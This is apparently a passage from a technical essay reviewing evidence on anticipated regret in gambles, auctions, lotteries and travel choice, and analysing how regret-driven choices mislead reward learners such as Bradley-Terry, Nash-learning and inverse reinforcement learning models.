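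They also reanalysed choices by 446 people from an experiment that Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017, in which participants saw the results of both options. Feedback raised the share of risky choices from 38 to 42 per cent. The effect again grew with the probability of winning, and this time feedback did make long shots less appealing. Neither dataset includes a direct measure of the regret people expected, so the case for regret depends on this pattern across probabilities.

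### Auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at £100 and bids £80. If she wins and learns that the next bid was £50, she may regret paying too much. If she loses and learns that the winner paid £85, she may regret missing a bargain. Economists call these winner regret and loser regret. A seller can make either more likely by announcing which bids will be revealed.

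Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, used this to address an old puzzle. When four risk-neutral bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, standard theory says that each should bid 75 per cent of her value, but people in experiments usually bid more. Economists often explain this by risk aversion. Filiz and Ozbay show that loser regret could have the same effect. If each pound of missed profit hurts $\alpha$ times as much as a pound of profit pleases, the bid becomes the following share of a bidder's value:

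$$\frac{3+3\alpha}{4+3\alpha}$$

They tested the idea on 96 New York University students in groups of four. Each student entered bids for ten possible values, one of which counted, and took part in only one auction, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. Students who knew that losers would see the winning bid offered about 87 per cent of their value, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1.23. Those who expected no information offered 79 per cent, and those who knew that winners would see the second-highest bid offered 77 per cent.

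The students also rated the regret they expected to feel, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.19 among students who would see the winning bid if they lost and 2.69 among those who would see the second-highest bid if they won. In the first group, students who expected more regret tended to bid more, though the correlation was modest.

Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, failed to find the effect with 624 students in Prague. They repeated the original procedure and also tried three new versions. The table gives average bids as a percentage of value:

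| Experiment | Participants in these two conditions | No information | Losers see the winning bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and Ozbay, four bidders | 64 | 79 | 87 |
| Prague, same procedure | 96 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| Prague, new procedure, four bidders | 96 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Prague, two bidders | 144 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| Prague, one bidder against a computer | 144 | 70.6 | 69.1 |

None of the Prague differences was statistically significant. Given how much bids varied in Prague, the exact repetition had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The stakes were also higher than in New York. Differences between the two groups of students could still explain the different results, but bids in Prague did not vary with feedback among business students, students of other subjects or people with experience of auctions.

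The results are different when people bid repeatedly. Revealing the winning bid generally raises bids in later rounds, although most of the studies that Katuščák and colleagues review found no difference in the first round. In *Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok also told some winners the second-highest bid, which lowered later bids. Bidders seem to respond to regret they have already felt, or simply to learn from what they see, and neither would show that they anticipated regret in their first auction.

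Katuščák and colleagues also point out that feedback matters only if ignorance reduces regret. Suppose a bidder values a painting at £80 and expects that, if her bid loses, the winner will have paid either £70 or £90, with equal probability. If she learns the price, she will regret missing a £10 gain half the time, an average of £5. If she does not learn it but imagines both possibilities, she may feel the same £5 of regret. Announcing the price should then not change her bid. Filiz and Ozbay suggest that the students who expected no information may have imagined such regret, since they too bid above 75 per cent.

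### The Dutch postcode lottery

In the Dutch postcode lottery, a player's ticket number is her postcode. Vravosinos, in *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*, notes that people who did not buy a ticket can learn from television and neighbours with the same postcode that they would have won. In an ordinary lottery, someone who doesn't buy a ticket usually has no number to check, unless she normally plays the same numbers.

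Zeelenberg and the marketing researcher Rik Pieters compared the postcode lottery with the Dutch State Lottery in 2004. The regret people expected to feel if they did not play helped predict whether they intended to play the postcode lottery, but not the State Lottery. This evidence from outside the laboratory is useful because the decision was familiar and the possible regret was large.

However, people were not randomly assigned to the two lotteries, which differ in more than feedback. The postcode lottery gives at least 40 per cent of its revenue to charity. When a postcode wins, neighbours with tickets also win money, so a person may buy a ticket to avoid envy as well as regret. Filiz and Ozbay found in their survey that losing bidders expected to feel envy too.

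### Patients with brain damage

If anticipated regret influences choices, people who cannot feel regret should choose differently. In 2004 Nathalie Camille and colleagues compared healthy people with a small group of patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes. Both groups chose repeatedly between two gambles and rated how they felt about the results. Healthy people felt worse when they saw that the rejected gamble would have paid more, and they learned to choose in ways that avoided this feeling. The patients' feelings depended much less on the rejected gamble, and they did not learn to avoid regret.

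There were few patients, and damage to this region can impair other abilities needed to make good choices. In a 2014 study by Sara Levens and colleagues, patients with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex reported emotions that were less sensitive to regret, while patients with damage to the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex tended to make worse choices. Feeling regret and using it to decide may therefore depend on partly different brain systems. These studies also used repeated choices with feedback, so it is hard to separate anticipated regret from learning in their results.

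### Why feedback can matter when cycles are rare

Evidence that expected feedback changes choices between gambles is much stronger than evidence for the intransitive cycles that regret theory predicts. Feedback can affect choices even without these cycles, because the cycles require a convex $Q$, whereas in the model of Cerrone and colleagues even proportional regret can make hidden results matter.

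The 1991 experiment by Loomes and colleagues could not have detected proportional regret, because participants could see what both gambles paid. They might have chosen differently if the rejected gamble's result had stayed hidden.

However, proportional regret cannot explain everything, because it has no effect when people see both results, and this feedback did change choices in the experiments of Nasioulas and colleagues. The preference they found for the likelier winner resembles the one Loewenfeld and Zheng found. Any cycles it caused would run opposite to the predicted direction, so a researcher who counted only the predicted cycles would conclude that regret had no effect.

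Feedback experiments can also detect weaker effects. Zeelenberg and colleagues used gambles of nearly equal appeal, so a slight dislike of being proved wrong was enough to change a choice. The same dislike might not change the choice of someone who clearly prefers one option. In Erev and colleagues' data, the overall shift was only four percentage points.

Many records of real choices do not show what people expected to learn afterwards about the option they rejected. Two people with the same values may appear to differ in their taste for risk because only one of them has a neighbour who bought the same lottery ticket, and so expects to learn whether it won even without buying it.

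## Regret models fitted to travel, consumer and large online choice data

Researchers also look for regret in ordinary choices, such as which route commuters take or which car people would buy. They fit a regret model and a utility model to the same choices and compare how well each predicts them. Transport researchers have done this most often, and they have also tried to infer from the fitted models how much people value a faster journey, which is much the same task as reward learning.

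### Random regret minimisation

Chorus, Arentze and Timmermans (2008), in *A Random Regret-Minimization model of travel choice*, introduced a model in which travellers choose the option they expect to regret least. At first, the model compared each option only with the best of the others. The version now in general use comes from Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, and compares each option with every rival, one attribute at a time. The regret of option $i$ is

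$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_m \ln\!\Big(1 + \exp\big(\beta_m (x_{jm} - x_{im})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_{im}$ is option $i$'s value on attribute $m$, such as its travel time, and $\beta_m$ is the importance of that attribute. For time and cost $\beta_m$ is negative, so the product is positive when the rival is faster or cheaper. The probability of choosing $i$ is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-R_i}}{\sum_j e^{-R_j}}$$

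The logarithm makes disadvantages count for more than advantages. If two options tie on an attribute, the comparison adds 0.69 to the regret of each. Falling behind by 2 raises that figure to 2.13, but moving ahead by 2 lowers it only to 0.13. A strength on one attribute therefore does not fully make up for an equal weakness on another.

Take three routes to work, with $\beta$ equal to −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro:

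| Route | Time | Cost | Share in utility model | Regret | Share in regret model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 min | €10 | 33% | 3.88 | 26% |
| Middle | 50 min | €8 | 33% | 3.25 | 48% |
| Slow | 60 min | €6 | 33% | 3.88 | 26% |

The standard utility model multiplies each attribute by its $\beta$ and adds the results. All three routes score −9, so each gets a third of the travellers. In the regret model, the fast route is 2 units worse than the slow one on cost, and the slow route is 2 units worse than the fast one on time. The middle route is never more than 1 unit behind, so it has the least regret and gets the most travellers. Psychologists and marketing researchers call this extra popularity of in-between options the compromise effect.

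If the slow route closes, the middle route loses its advantage and the regret model predicts an even split. With any two options, the model gives the same predictions as the standard utility model, because

$$\ln(1+e^{a}) - \ln(1+e^{-a}) = a$$

In regret theory, too, regret proportional to the shortfall cancels out of a choice between two options. A learner that collects only pairwise comparisons could therefore never detect the kind of regret that Chorus describes, but that regret would not distort its estimates of $\beta$.

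### A different kind of regret

Baillon and colleagues list random regret minimisation among the regret models, but it differs from regret theory in what people compare. Regret theory applies $Q$ to the utilities of whole outcomes, so when nothing is uncertain, it predicts people take the option with the highest utility. In Chorus's model, the traveller knows every time and cost in advance. If she takes the fast route, she already knows it costs €4 more than the slow one, and nothing she learns later can make the slow route look better than she expected.

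The "regret" in random regret minimization models is closer to discomfort about a trade-off than to anticipated regret. In *Random regret minimization for consumer choice modeling*, Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker (2014) themselves suggest grouping the model with others in which the set of options affects preferences, rather than with theories of regret.

### How well the regret model fits

Chorus and his co-authors reviewed 43 published comparisons between the regret model and a utility model. The regret model fitted significantly better in 15, the utility model in another 15, and 13 were ties. Only five comparisons used real-life choices; the rest used hypothetical choices from surveys. Seven comparisons also measured how much probability each model gave to choices left out of the fitting. The regret model did better in four, the utility model in one, and two were ties.

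The differences in fit between regret and utility models were nearly always small. In *Consumer surplus for random regret minimisation models* (Dekker and Chorus, 2018), 390 Dutch commuters each made nine choices among three routes. The regret model fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −2,605 against −2,613 for the utility model. Over 3,510 choices, this means it gave the chosen route a typical probability of 47.6 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for the utility model. The gap was wider in a question with a clear compromise route, where theory predicts a difference. The regret model predicted that 27 per cent of commuters would choose that route, which matched the observed share, while the utility model predicted 23 per cent.

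Models that fit almost equally well can still imply different preferences. When Chorus fitted a regret model and a utility-maximisation model to 1,000 choices of shopping centre, the space given to groceries mattered about twice as much, relative to distance, in the regret model. In a study of company-car drivers, the two models' predicted market shares differed by more than five percentage points in 26 per cent of cases, and in about 7 per cent of choice situations the models predicted different options would be the most popular.

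Van Cranenburgh, Guevara and Chorus (2015), in *New insights on random regret minimization models*, explain why the fit differs so little. When the differences between options are small after multiplication by $\beta$, the regret curve is almost straight and the model behaves much like a utility model. The sizes of the $\beta$s and the range of the attributes therefore limit how much regret the model can express. In the paper's reanalysis of ten datasets, the original model imposed very little regret. On four of them, a version with an extra parameter for the strength of regret fitted much better than either older model.

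### What a better fit shows about motive

Some of the pattern in the 2014 review looks like an effect of regret. The regret model tended to fit better for choices of car, dating profile and transport policy, and the utility model for leisure activities and drivers' routes. Psychologists have found that people anticipate regret more when a decision is important or difficult, or when they may have to defend it. In one study of car purchases, the regret model fitted better for household members who had a lot of responsibility for the decision, and the two models fitted equally well for those who had little.

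But people may choose a compromise for reasons other than regret. Dekker and Chorus relate the shape of their regret curve to a dislike of extremes and to loss aversion, with the competing option's time or cost as the reference point. Someone who expects to have to justify a choice may also find the middle option easiest to defend.

A person who feels no regret could produce the same shares as in the three-route example if each extra delay or price increase bothered her more than the one before. Suppose that going from 40 to 50 minutes lowers her utility by 0.69, and going from 50 to 60 lowers it by another 1.31. Paying €8 instead of €6 also lowers it by 0.69, and paying €10 instead of €8 lowers it by another 1.31. The middle route then lowers her utility by 1.38 in total and each of the others lowers it by 2, so a utility model with these values predicts shares of 48, 26 and 26 per cent,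 as the regret model does.

Closing the slow route would separate the two explanations. The regret model predicts that half the remaining travellers will take the middle route, while this utility model predicts 65 per cent. Records from a road network that never changes cannot provide this test. Even when the options vary, a more elaborate utility model with terms for context can produce a compromise effect without regret. Chorus and colleagues list several such models, but they knew of only two studies that had compared the regret model with any non-linear utility model. Almost all of the 43 comparisons therefore test the regret model only against the simplest alternative.

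*Random Regret Minimization and Hypothetical Bias in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Jiang, Penn and Hu, 2024) uses people's own statements, rather than fit alone, to distinguish the two decision rules. This could help where several models fit equally well, though people may not know why they chose as they did.

### Putting a value on faster journeys

Governments need to know what a faster road is worth to travellers, and economists usually infer this from travellers' choices. In the standard utility model, the value of a minute saved is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. With the $\beta$s from the example, that is 0.1/0.5 euros a minute, or €12 an hour, whichever route the traveller takes.

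The natural counterpart in the regret model is the extra regret from one more minute divided by the extra regret from one more euro. On the middle route this again gives €12 an hour. On the fast route it gives about €3, because that route is already faster and more expensive than the others. On the slow route it gives about €50. The same person, with the same $\beta$s, has three values of time, and adding a fourth road would change each of them. *Indifference based Value of Time measures for Random Regret Minimisation models* (Dekker, 2014) examines a measure of this kind and sets out its limits as a guide to individual and social welfare.

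More fundamentally, the regret model does not connect regret with income. In a utility model, economists can convert a gain in utility into money by dividing it by the utility of one extra euro. But if a traveller in the regret model receives €10, the cost differences between routes stay the same, so her regret does not change. Dekker and Chorus therefore have no rate for converting regret into money.

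They solve this by treating the probability of choosing a route as a demand curve. They imagine a rising tax on one route and add up what the traveller would pay before she gave it up. For the fastest and most expensive route in their Dutch survey, this gives €5.51 with the regret model and €7.00 with the utility model. Cutting that route's travel time by five minutes is worth €0.96 with the regret model and €1.43, or 49 per cent more, with the utility model, although the two models predicted the commuters' choices almost equally well.

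The method measures the benefit only for the route that changes. When one route improves, the others look worse by comparison, and the regret of taking them goes up. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the total benefit. If several routes change at once, the estimate depends on the order in which the economist considers them. Neither problem arises in the standard utility model.

Dekker and Chorus also rely on the premise that if people's behaviour changes, their welfare has probably changed too, so they don't have to decide whether regret is part of welfare or only affects the choice. A reward learner that used the same premise would count an option as better for a person whenever a change in the other options made her more likely to choose it. These problems already matter in practice because, according to TU Delft's *Random Regret Minimization Model*, researchers and the Dutch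 infrastructure ministry have developed a regret-based version of the national transport model.

### Regret in the BEAST model

Studies of choices between gambles have also moved towards large datasets. One of the most successful models for predicting them is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, which Ido Erev and colleagues presented in 2017 in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*. In this model, a person chooses option A over option B when

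$$\big[EV_A - EV_B\big] + \big[ST_A - ST_B\big] + e > 0$$

$EV$ is an option's expected value in money, and $e$ is random error. $ST$ is the average of a few outcomes the person imagines, sometimes in proportion to their real probabilities. At other times she treats all outcomes as equally likely, thinks only of the worst one, or notices only whether she gains or loses.

Erev and his co-authors describe one of the tendencies behind the model as an effort to minimise "the probability of immediate regret". This tendency arises because people in the model imagine only a small number of outcomes. In the earlier example, a 90 per cent chance of 40 points has the same expected value as a sure 36. If a person imagines one outcome using the real probabilities, she imagines a win, and so takes the gamble, 90 per cent of the time. If she imagines five, the gamble has the higher average only when all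 five are wins, which happens 59 per cent of the time. She therefore tends to choose the option that will probably give the better result, even if it occasionally does much worse.

A regret-averse person would take the sure 36. BEAST's regret thus depends mainly on how often the other option does better, while regret aversion depends on how much better it does. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* reports that feedback makes people more sensitive to the probability of regret.

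Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, point to another way BEAST includes regret. The model assumes that a person imagines both options under similar luck, so a good outcome for one tends to come with a good outcome for the other. If luck is fully shared, a coin toss for 102 points never yields fewer points than a coin toss for 100. If each coin landed independently, it would yield fewer a quarter of the time.

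### Prediction competitions and large datasets

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) describes a 2018 competition to predict choices between gambles. The organisers released data on 210 problems and kept another 60 secret. Each of the 20 entries was scored by the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner, which combined machine learning with BEAST's predictions and features based on BEAST's psychological assumptions, scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning, a variant of BEAST, scored 22.7, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2.

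For choices under risk without feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 on its own, compared with 7.2 for the better of two versions of prospect theory. BEAST's better score does not isolate the effect of regret, because the model also includes expected value, pessimism and the other tendencies.

Larger datasets have since appeared, including choices13k, with about 13,000 problems. Plonsky and colleagues found that the machine-learning version of BEAST, now called BEAST-GB, predicts better than deep learning models on large datasets. The published version of their paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), concludes that behavioural theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory does poorly by itself.

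Some researchers also use BEAST to generate training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tests models pretrained on 20,000 artificial choices labelled by BEAST. This pretraining gives the models BEAST's assumptions about regret before they are fitted to human choices.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

In 2022 Lisheng He and colleagues compared 58 models of risky choice and found that a version of prospect theory predicted choices best. They left out BEAST because it needs simulations to make predictions. Agassi and Plonsky added it, along with a more flexible version called AdaBEAST, and tested the models on 1,565 problems from 15 datasets.

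When the models had already been fitted to other choices by the same person, prospect theory was still the most accurate. AdaBEAST ranked fifth for problems with both gains and losses and tenth for problems with gains only. The differences in accuracy were smaller when the models predicted the choices of new people. For problems with both gains and losses, neither version of BEAST was significantly less accurate than prospect theory. For problems with gains only, salience theory ranked first, but it was not significantly more accurate than AdaBEAST.

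These models explain the same choices in different ways. Prospect theory distorts the values of money and probabilities and does not include regret. BEAST distorts neither and relies on imagined outcomes that include a form of regret. Salience theory relies on attention to large differences. A model's accuracy therefore does not show which process produced the choices.

More data of the same kind may not show whether regret shaped the choices, because a utility model with enough flexible terms can fit choices that regret produced, and a regret model can fit choices that came from a curved utility function. Under prospect theory, the shopper who bought the breakdown policy could have done so because of how she values losses and the extra weight she gives a small chance of a breakdown. Under BEAST, she could have bought it because she imagined the worst outcome, even if a pound of the repair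 bill matters no more to her than a pound of the premium. Her assistant's estimate of how much a repair bill matters to her would therefore depend on which model it used.

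## What a reward learner infers when regret drives the choices

Few reward learners use prospect theory or BEAST. The standard ones assume that people maximise expected utility apart from random errors. A single insurance purchase shows how wrong the resulting inferences about a regret-averse buyer can be.

### An insurance purchase

Songyu He gives the example of a person who can buy insurance for \$20. An accident has a 10 per cent chance, and costs her \$100 if she is insured and \$200 if she is not:

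| | Accident (10%) | No accident (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −120 | −20 |
| Decline | −200 | 0 |

Buying leaves her \$10 worse off on average. Suppose that her utility is proportional to money and her regret function is $Q(d) = d^k$. The policy puts her \$80 ahead if there is an accident and \$20 behind if there isn't, so she buys it when

$$0.1 \times 80^k > 0.9 \times 20^k, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > \frac{\ln 9}{\ln 4} \approx 1.585$$

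She buys with an exponent of 1.6, but would decline with the 1.5 used in the earlier examples. Regret proportional to the shortfall ($k = 1$) has no effect here, because she will know whether she had an accident whichever option she takes.

Now suppose that a learner watches her buy and assumes expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion. This is a common utility function, $u(x) = -e^{-ax}$, in which a larger $a$ means more caution and a person's wealth makes no difference. Buying has the higher expected utility only if

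$$0.1\,e^{120a} + 0.9\,e^{20a} \le 0.1\,e^{200a} + 0.9$$

which requires $a$ to be at least about 0.0054. If she buys the policy every time, the learner will end up with an estimate in that range.

Suppose next that someone offers her an even chance of winning \$150 or losing \$100. She would take the bet, since she values money in proportion to its amount and the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. A learner with $a$ above about 0.0033 would refuse it for her. With $a = 0.0054$, the learner would estimate that the bet is as bad for her as a certain loss of \$14, when it is worth \$25 to her on average.

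If the learner observes her accepting the bet as well as buying the policy, no single value of $a$ can explain both choices, but a more flexible utility function can. That function could be a straight line from gains of \$150 down to losses of \$120, then become at least 2.25 times as steep for larger losses. A learner with this function would fit all the data but still get her preferences wrong, because it would turn down an even chance of winning \$250 or losing \$200, which she would also take.

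The experiments on correlation found hardly anyone who favoured rare large wins in the way such a convex $Q$ predicts, so this exact error may be uncommon. But when the result of the rejected option can stay hidden, even proportional regret can change a choice, and the learner will again attribute the change to $u$.

### Scores fitted to a cycle

When regret produces an intransitive cycle, a Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the choices at all. Suppose that a person always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and that the data contain each pair equally often. Let $d_1 = r(A) - r(B)$, $d_2 = r(B) - r(C)$ and $d_3 = r(C) - r(A)$. The loss is

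$$\ln(1+e^{-d_1}) + \ln(1+e^{-d_2}) + \ln(1+e^{-d_3})$$

The three differences always add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. Each term is a convex function of its difference, so the total is smallest when the differences are equal, which means all three are zero. The fitted model therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although the person always makes the same choice from a given pair.

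*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that when both options in each comparison come from the same pool, the best Bradley-Terry fit matches each option's average win rate against that pool. In an evenly sampled cycle, every option wins one comparison and loses one, so the average win rates are equal and the scores must be too.

They also prove that if the model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, its scores depend on which options the developers sampled. In the cycle, if the data contain A against B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A 0.84 points above B, with C halfway between them. The model then predicts that the person will choose A over B 70 per cent of the time, but B over C and C over A only 40 per cent of the time. Its ranking of A, then C, then B results only from how often each pair appears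 in the data.

In such cases, the fitting procedure finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The paper also gives an exact condition for a perfect fit. For three options, it implies that the odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must multiply to 1. A person who makes each of these choices 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 for each, which multiply to 64 rather than 1.

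Equal scores predict choices badly, but they can still estimate values correctly. In the worked example of a cycle, A, B and C had the same expected utility, so equal scores were correct. In the preference reversal example, the three choices also formed a cycle, which would give every option the same score even though their expected utilities differed.

Seeing only part of a cycle can be worse than seeing all of it. If the data contain only choices between the long shot and the sure sum, and the person always takes the long shot, its fitted value exceeds that of the sure sum by an amount that grows without limit. The learner becomes certain that the person ranks the long shot higher, although $u$ ranks the sure sum higher.

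### Preference models that allow cycles

Some developers have responded by replacing the single score with a pairwise preference model, which takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains a chatbot on such a model by looking for a policy, or rule for producing answers, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators.

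*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers $v$ instead of a score and compares two answers by

$$s(y, y') = v(y)^\top W\, v(y')$$

where the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the answers reverses the sign. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and $s$ is the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle, since each has a score of 0.87 against the next, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 70 per cent.

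A model like this can store a regret-averse person's choices accurately, but nothing in it corresponds to $u$, because no point on a circle ranks above any other. Even where there is no cycle, as with the insurance buyer, the model would record only that she prefers buying to declining. It would record the same preference for someone who feels no regret but is badly hurt by large losses.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, come closer to separating the two. Their model adds an ordinary score difference to a cyclic term that averages to zero over all possible opponents. They point out that the General Preference Model cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a complicated cycle, whereas theirs can by giving that answer a high score. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, their model improved on both older models, by 1.23 per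 cent with one small language model.

It would be natural to read the score as the person's values and the cyclic term as her regret, but the preference reversal shows that this is wrong. Under such a split, an option's score is its average margin over all the options, counting a margin of zero against itself. With the utilities and regret function from that example, the margins give these results:

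| Option | Expected utility | Score after removing the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 10.2 | 1.81 |
| Sure sum | 10.0 | −1.05 |
| Long shot | 9.0 | −0.76 |

The long shot scores higher than the sure sum, although its expected utility is lower. Regret inflated its margin over the sure sum, and averaging removed only some of the effect. The method separates consistent preferences from cyclic ones, and regret can contribute to both.

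*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium in Nash learning has to randomise if no option wins a majority against all the others. For this person, it would choose each option a third of the time, for an average utility of 9.73. But if she saw all three options together and added up her comparisons, she would take the likely win, which is worth 10.2.

Randomising makes more sense when the cycle comes from disagreement between people. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three raters each rank three answers consistently, yet a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents such cases, known as the Condorcet paradox, as a reason to use Nash learning. A cycle in pooled ratings is therefore poor evidence that any single rater has cyclic preferences, and even poorer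 evidence of regret.

### Values and biases from behaviour alone

A learner might instead try to infer a person's values and her way of choosing at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour can never settle both. They call the link between values and actions a planner. It contains all of a person's rationality and biases, and for any values whatever there is some planner that turns them into the behaviour the learner saw. The insurance purchase has at least six explanations:

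| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Money, in proportion to its amount | By regret theory, with an exponent above 1.585 |
| Money, with a strong dislike of large losses | By expected utility |
| Money, in proportion to its amount | By expected utility, believing that an accident has more than a 20 per cent chance |
| Having insurance, for its own sake | By taking whatever she values most at that moment |
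| Nothing | By buying insurance regardless |
| Losing money | By acting against her own interests |

The last three explanations look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simplicity does not exclude them. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The fourth and fifth are hardly longer than that, because each restates the behaviour and adds a trivial rule. The sixth reverses both the values and the planner of the first, which takes only a few extra symbols.

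The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, for which choices and for which people, and much of this information is not in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offered this last step as a conjecture. They also noted that the whole argument needs a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

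Explanations like the fourth can do practical harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies learners that mistake a step towards a goal for the goal itself. In its main example, the learned reward for each situation includes the value of what that situation leads to. A system that maximises this learned reward averages −1 per step under the true reward, when a positive average was possible. An assistant that came to value insurance for its own sake might similarly keep buying cover that protects its user from very little.

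The obvious reply is that people come much closer to pursuing their interests than to defeating them. A learner that assumes this can dismiss the last explanation, and a slightly more detailed assumption would let it dismiss the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, since they concluded that learners need some such assumption, which they called normative because observation alone cannot supply it. They thought that people share assumptions of this kind, which is how they understand each other.

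This reply does not solve the main difficulty with regret, however. The first three explanations in the table all describe someone who pursues her own interests fairly sensibly, and each needs one unusual number (an exponent, a degree of risk aversion or a probability). So neither a preference for simplicity nor a general belief in human competence gives a reason to choose one over the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that regret theory helps to explain. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

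More varied data is a better reply. The first two explanations make different predictions about the even-odds bets, so a learner that saw enough choices of different kinds could tell them apart, but only if it assumed that $u$ and $Q$ stay the same from one choice to the next. If the planner can be anything, it may treat bets and insurance differently, and no number of observations will show which explanation is right.

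*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economics and machine learning independently arrived at nearly the same formulas for inferring preferences from behaviour over time. In both fields, more than one reward function can explain the same choices. A system that only has to imitate people can use any reward function that predicts their choices well, but the shopping assistant needs the right one, as does an economist who wants to know how a new tax would affect people's welfare.

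Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about biased learning in *From Observation to Intervention*. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and who, because of a fixed bias, sometimes sees a failure as a success. If she misreads half of her failures this way, options that succeed 20 and 60 per cent of the time appear to succeed 60 and 80 per cent of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really have those rates. An observer who sees only her actions can do no better than guess which of the two she is, however long it watches.

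Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect some biases by changing the outcomes of a user's choices. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up, but a user with a strong confirmation bias will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. This test works because confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes, so the test can fail for a fixed bias.

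The theorem does not apply directly to anticipated regret, because anticipated regret is not a mistake about how often things succeed. But regret responds to whether people will learn the result of the option they rejected, and an observer can change that. Watching someone who always gets the same feedback would not reveal this effect.

### Errors that a learner tolerates

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so we need to know which errors do little damage. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three most common models. The first assumes that people always act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often, following an exponential rule. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that they maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

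The optimality model tolerates no error about how the person chooses. With Boltzmann rationality, the learner can still find the best behaviour for the person as long as she takes the best action in each situation more often than any other, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. But it can correctly rank all possible behaviours only if its sole error is about how random her choices are. With the entropy model, it can do so only if its sole error is about the size of the bonus.

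Suppose a woman is better off declining an insurance policy, and without regret she would decline it 90 per cent of the time. If regret lowers this to 60 per cent, a Boltzmann learner still infers that she is better off without the policy. But it estimates the size of the advantage from the logarithm of the odds that she declines, which falls from 2.20 to 0.41. If regret does not affect her other choices, the learner will put the advantage at less than a fifth of its true size and may give it up too readily for something else. If regret lowers the figure to 40 per cent, the learner will wrongly infer that she is better off with the policy.

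The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the learner watched her. Skalse and Abate showed that none of the three models can guarantee the right behaviour once the consequences of actions change, even if the human model is perfectly accurate. Using an insurance purchase to decide about a bet involves such a change.

Skalse and Abate's later results, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), are more pessimistic. They measured the error in a learned reward as its distance from the true reward, on a scale from 0, where both rank all behaviour identically, to 1. For any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce an error close to 1. A slightly wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can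 produce an error of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated.

Very different values can lead to nearly the same behaviour. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee and someone who slightly prefers coffee to tea both choose almost at random, so a small misreading of their choices can lead a reward learner to infer the opposite preference. Regret also changes choices most easily when the options are almost equally appealing, as they were in some of the feedback experiments.

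These theorems describe the worst case, and most errors will be less harmful. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner could avoid some of the problems by considering a narrower range of reward functions that still includes the true one. More encouragingly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the learned reward works about as well in new environments as a person's own behaviour would justify, if that behaviour is what the learner's model would predict for a reward function close to her true one.

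Weak regret may meet this condition. The insurance buyer's regret does not, at least if the learner fits her choices with the flexible utility function, which weights each dollar lost beyond \$120 more than twice as heavily as she does. The theorem also guarantees only that the learner will match the person, so a learner that met the condition could still repeat any losses her regret had caused.

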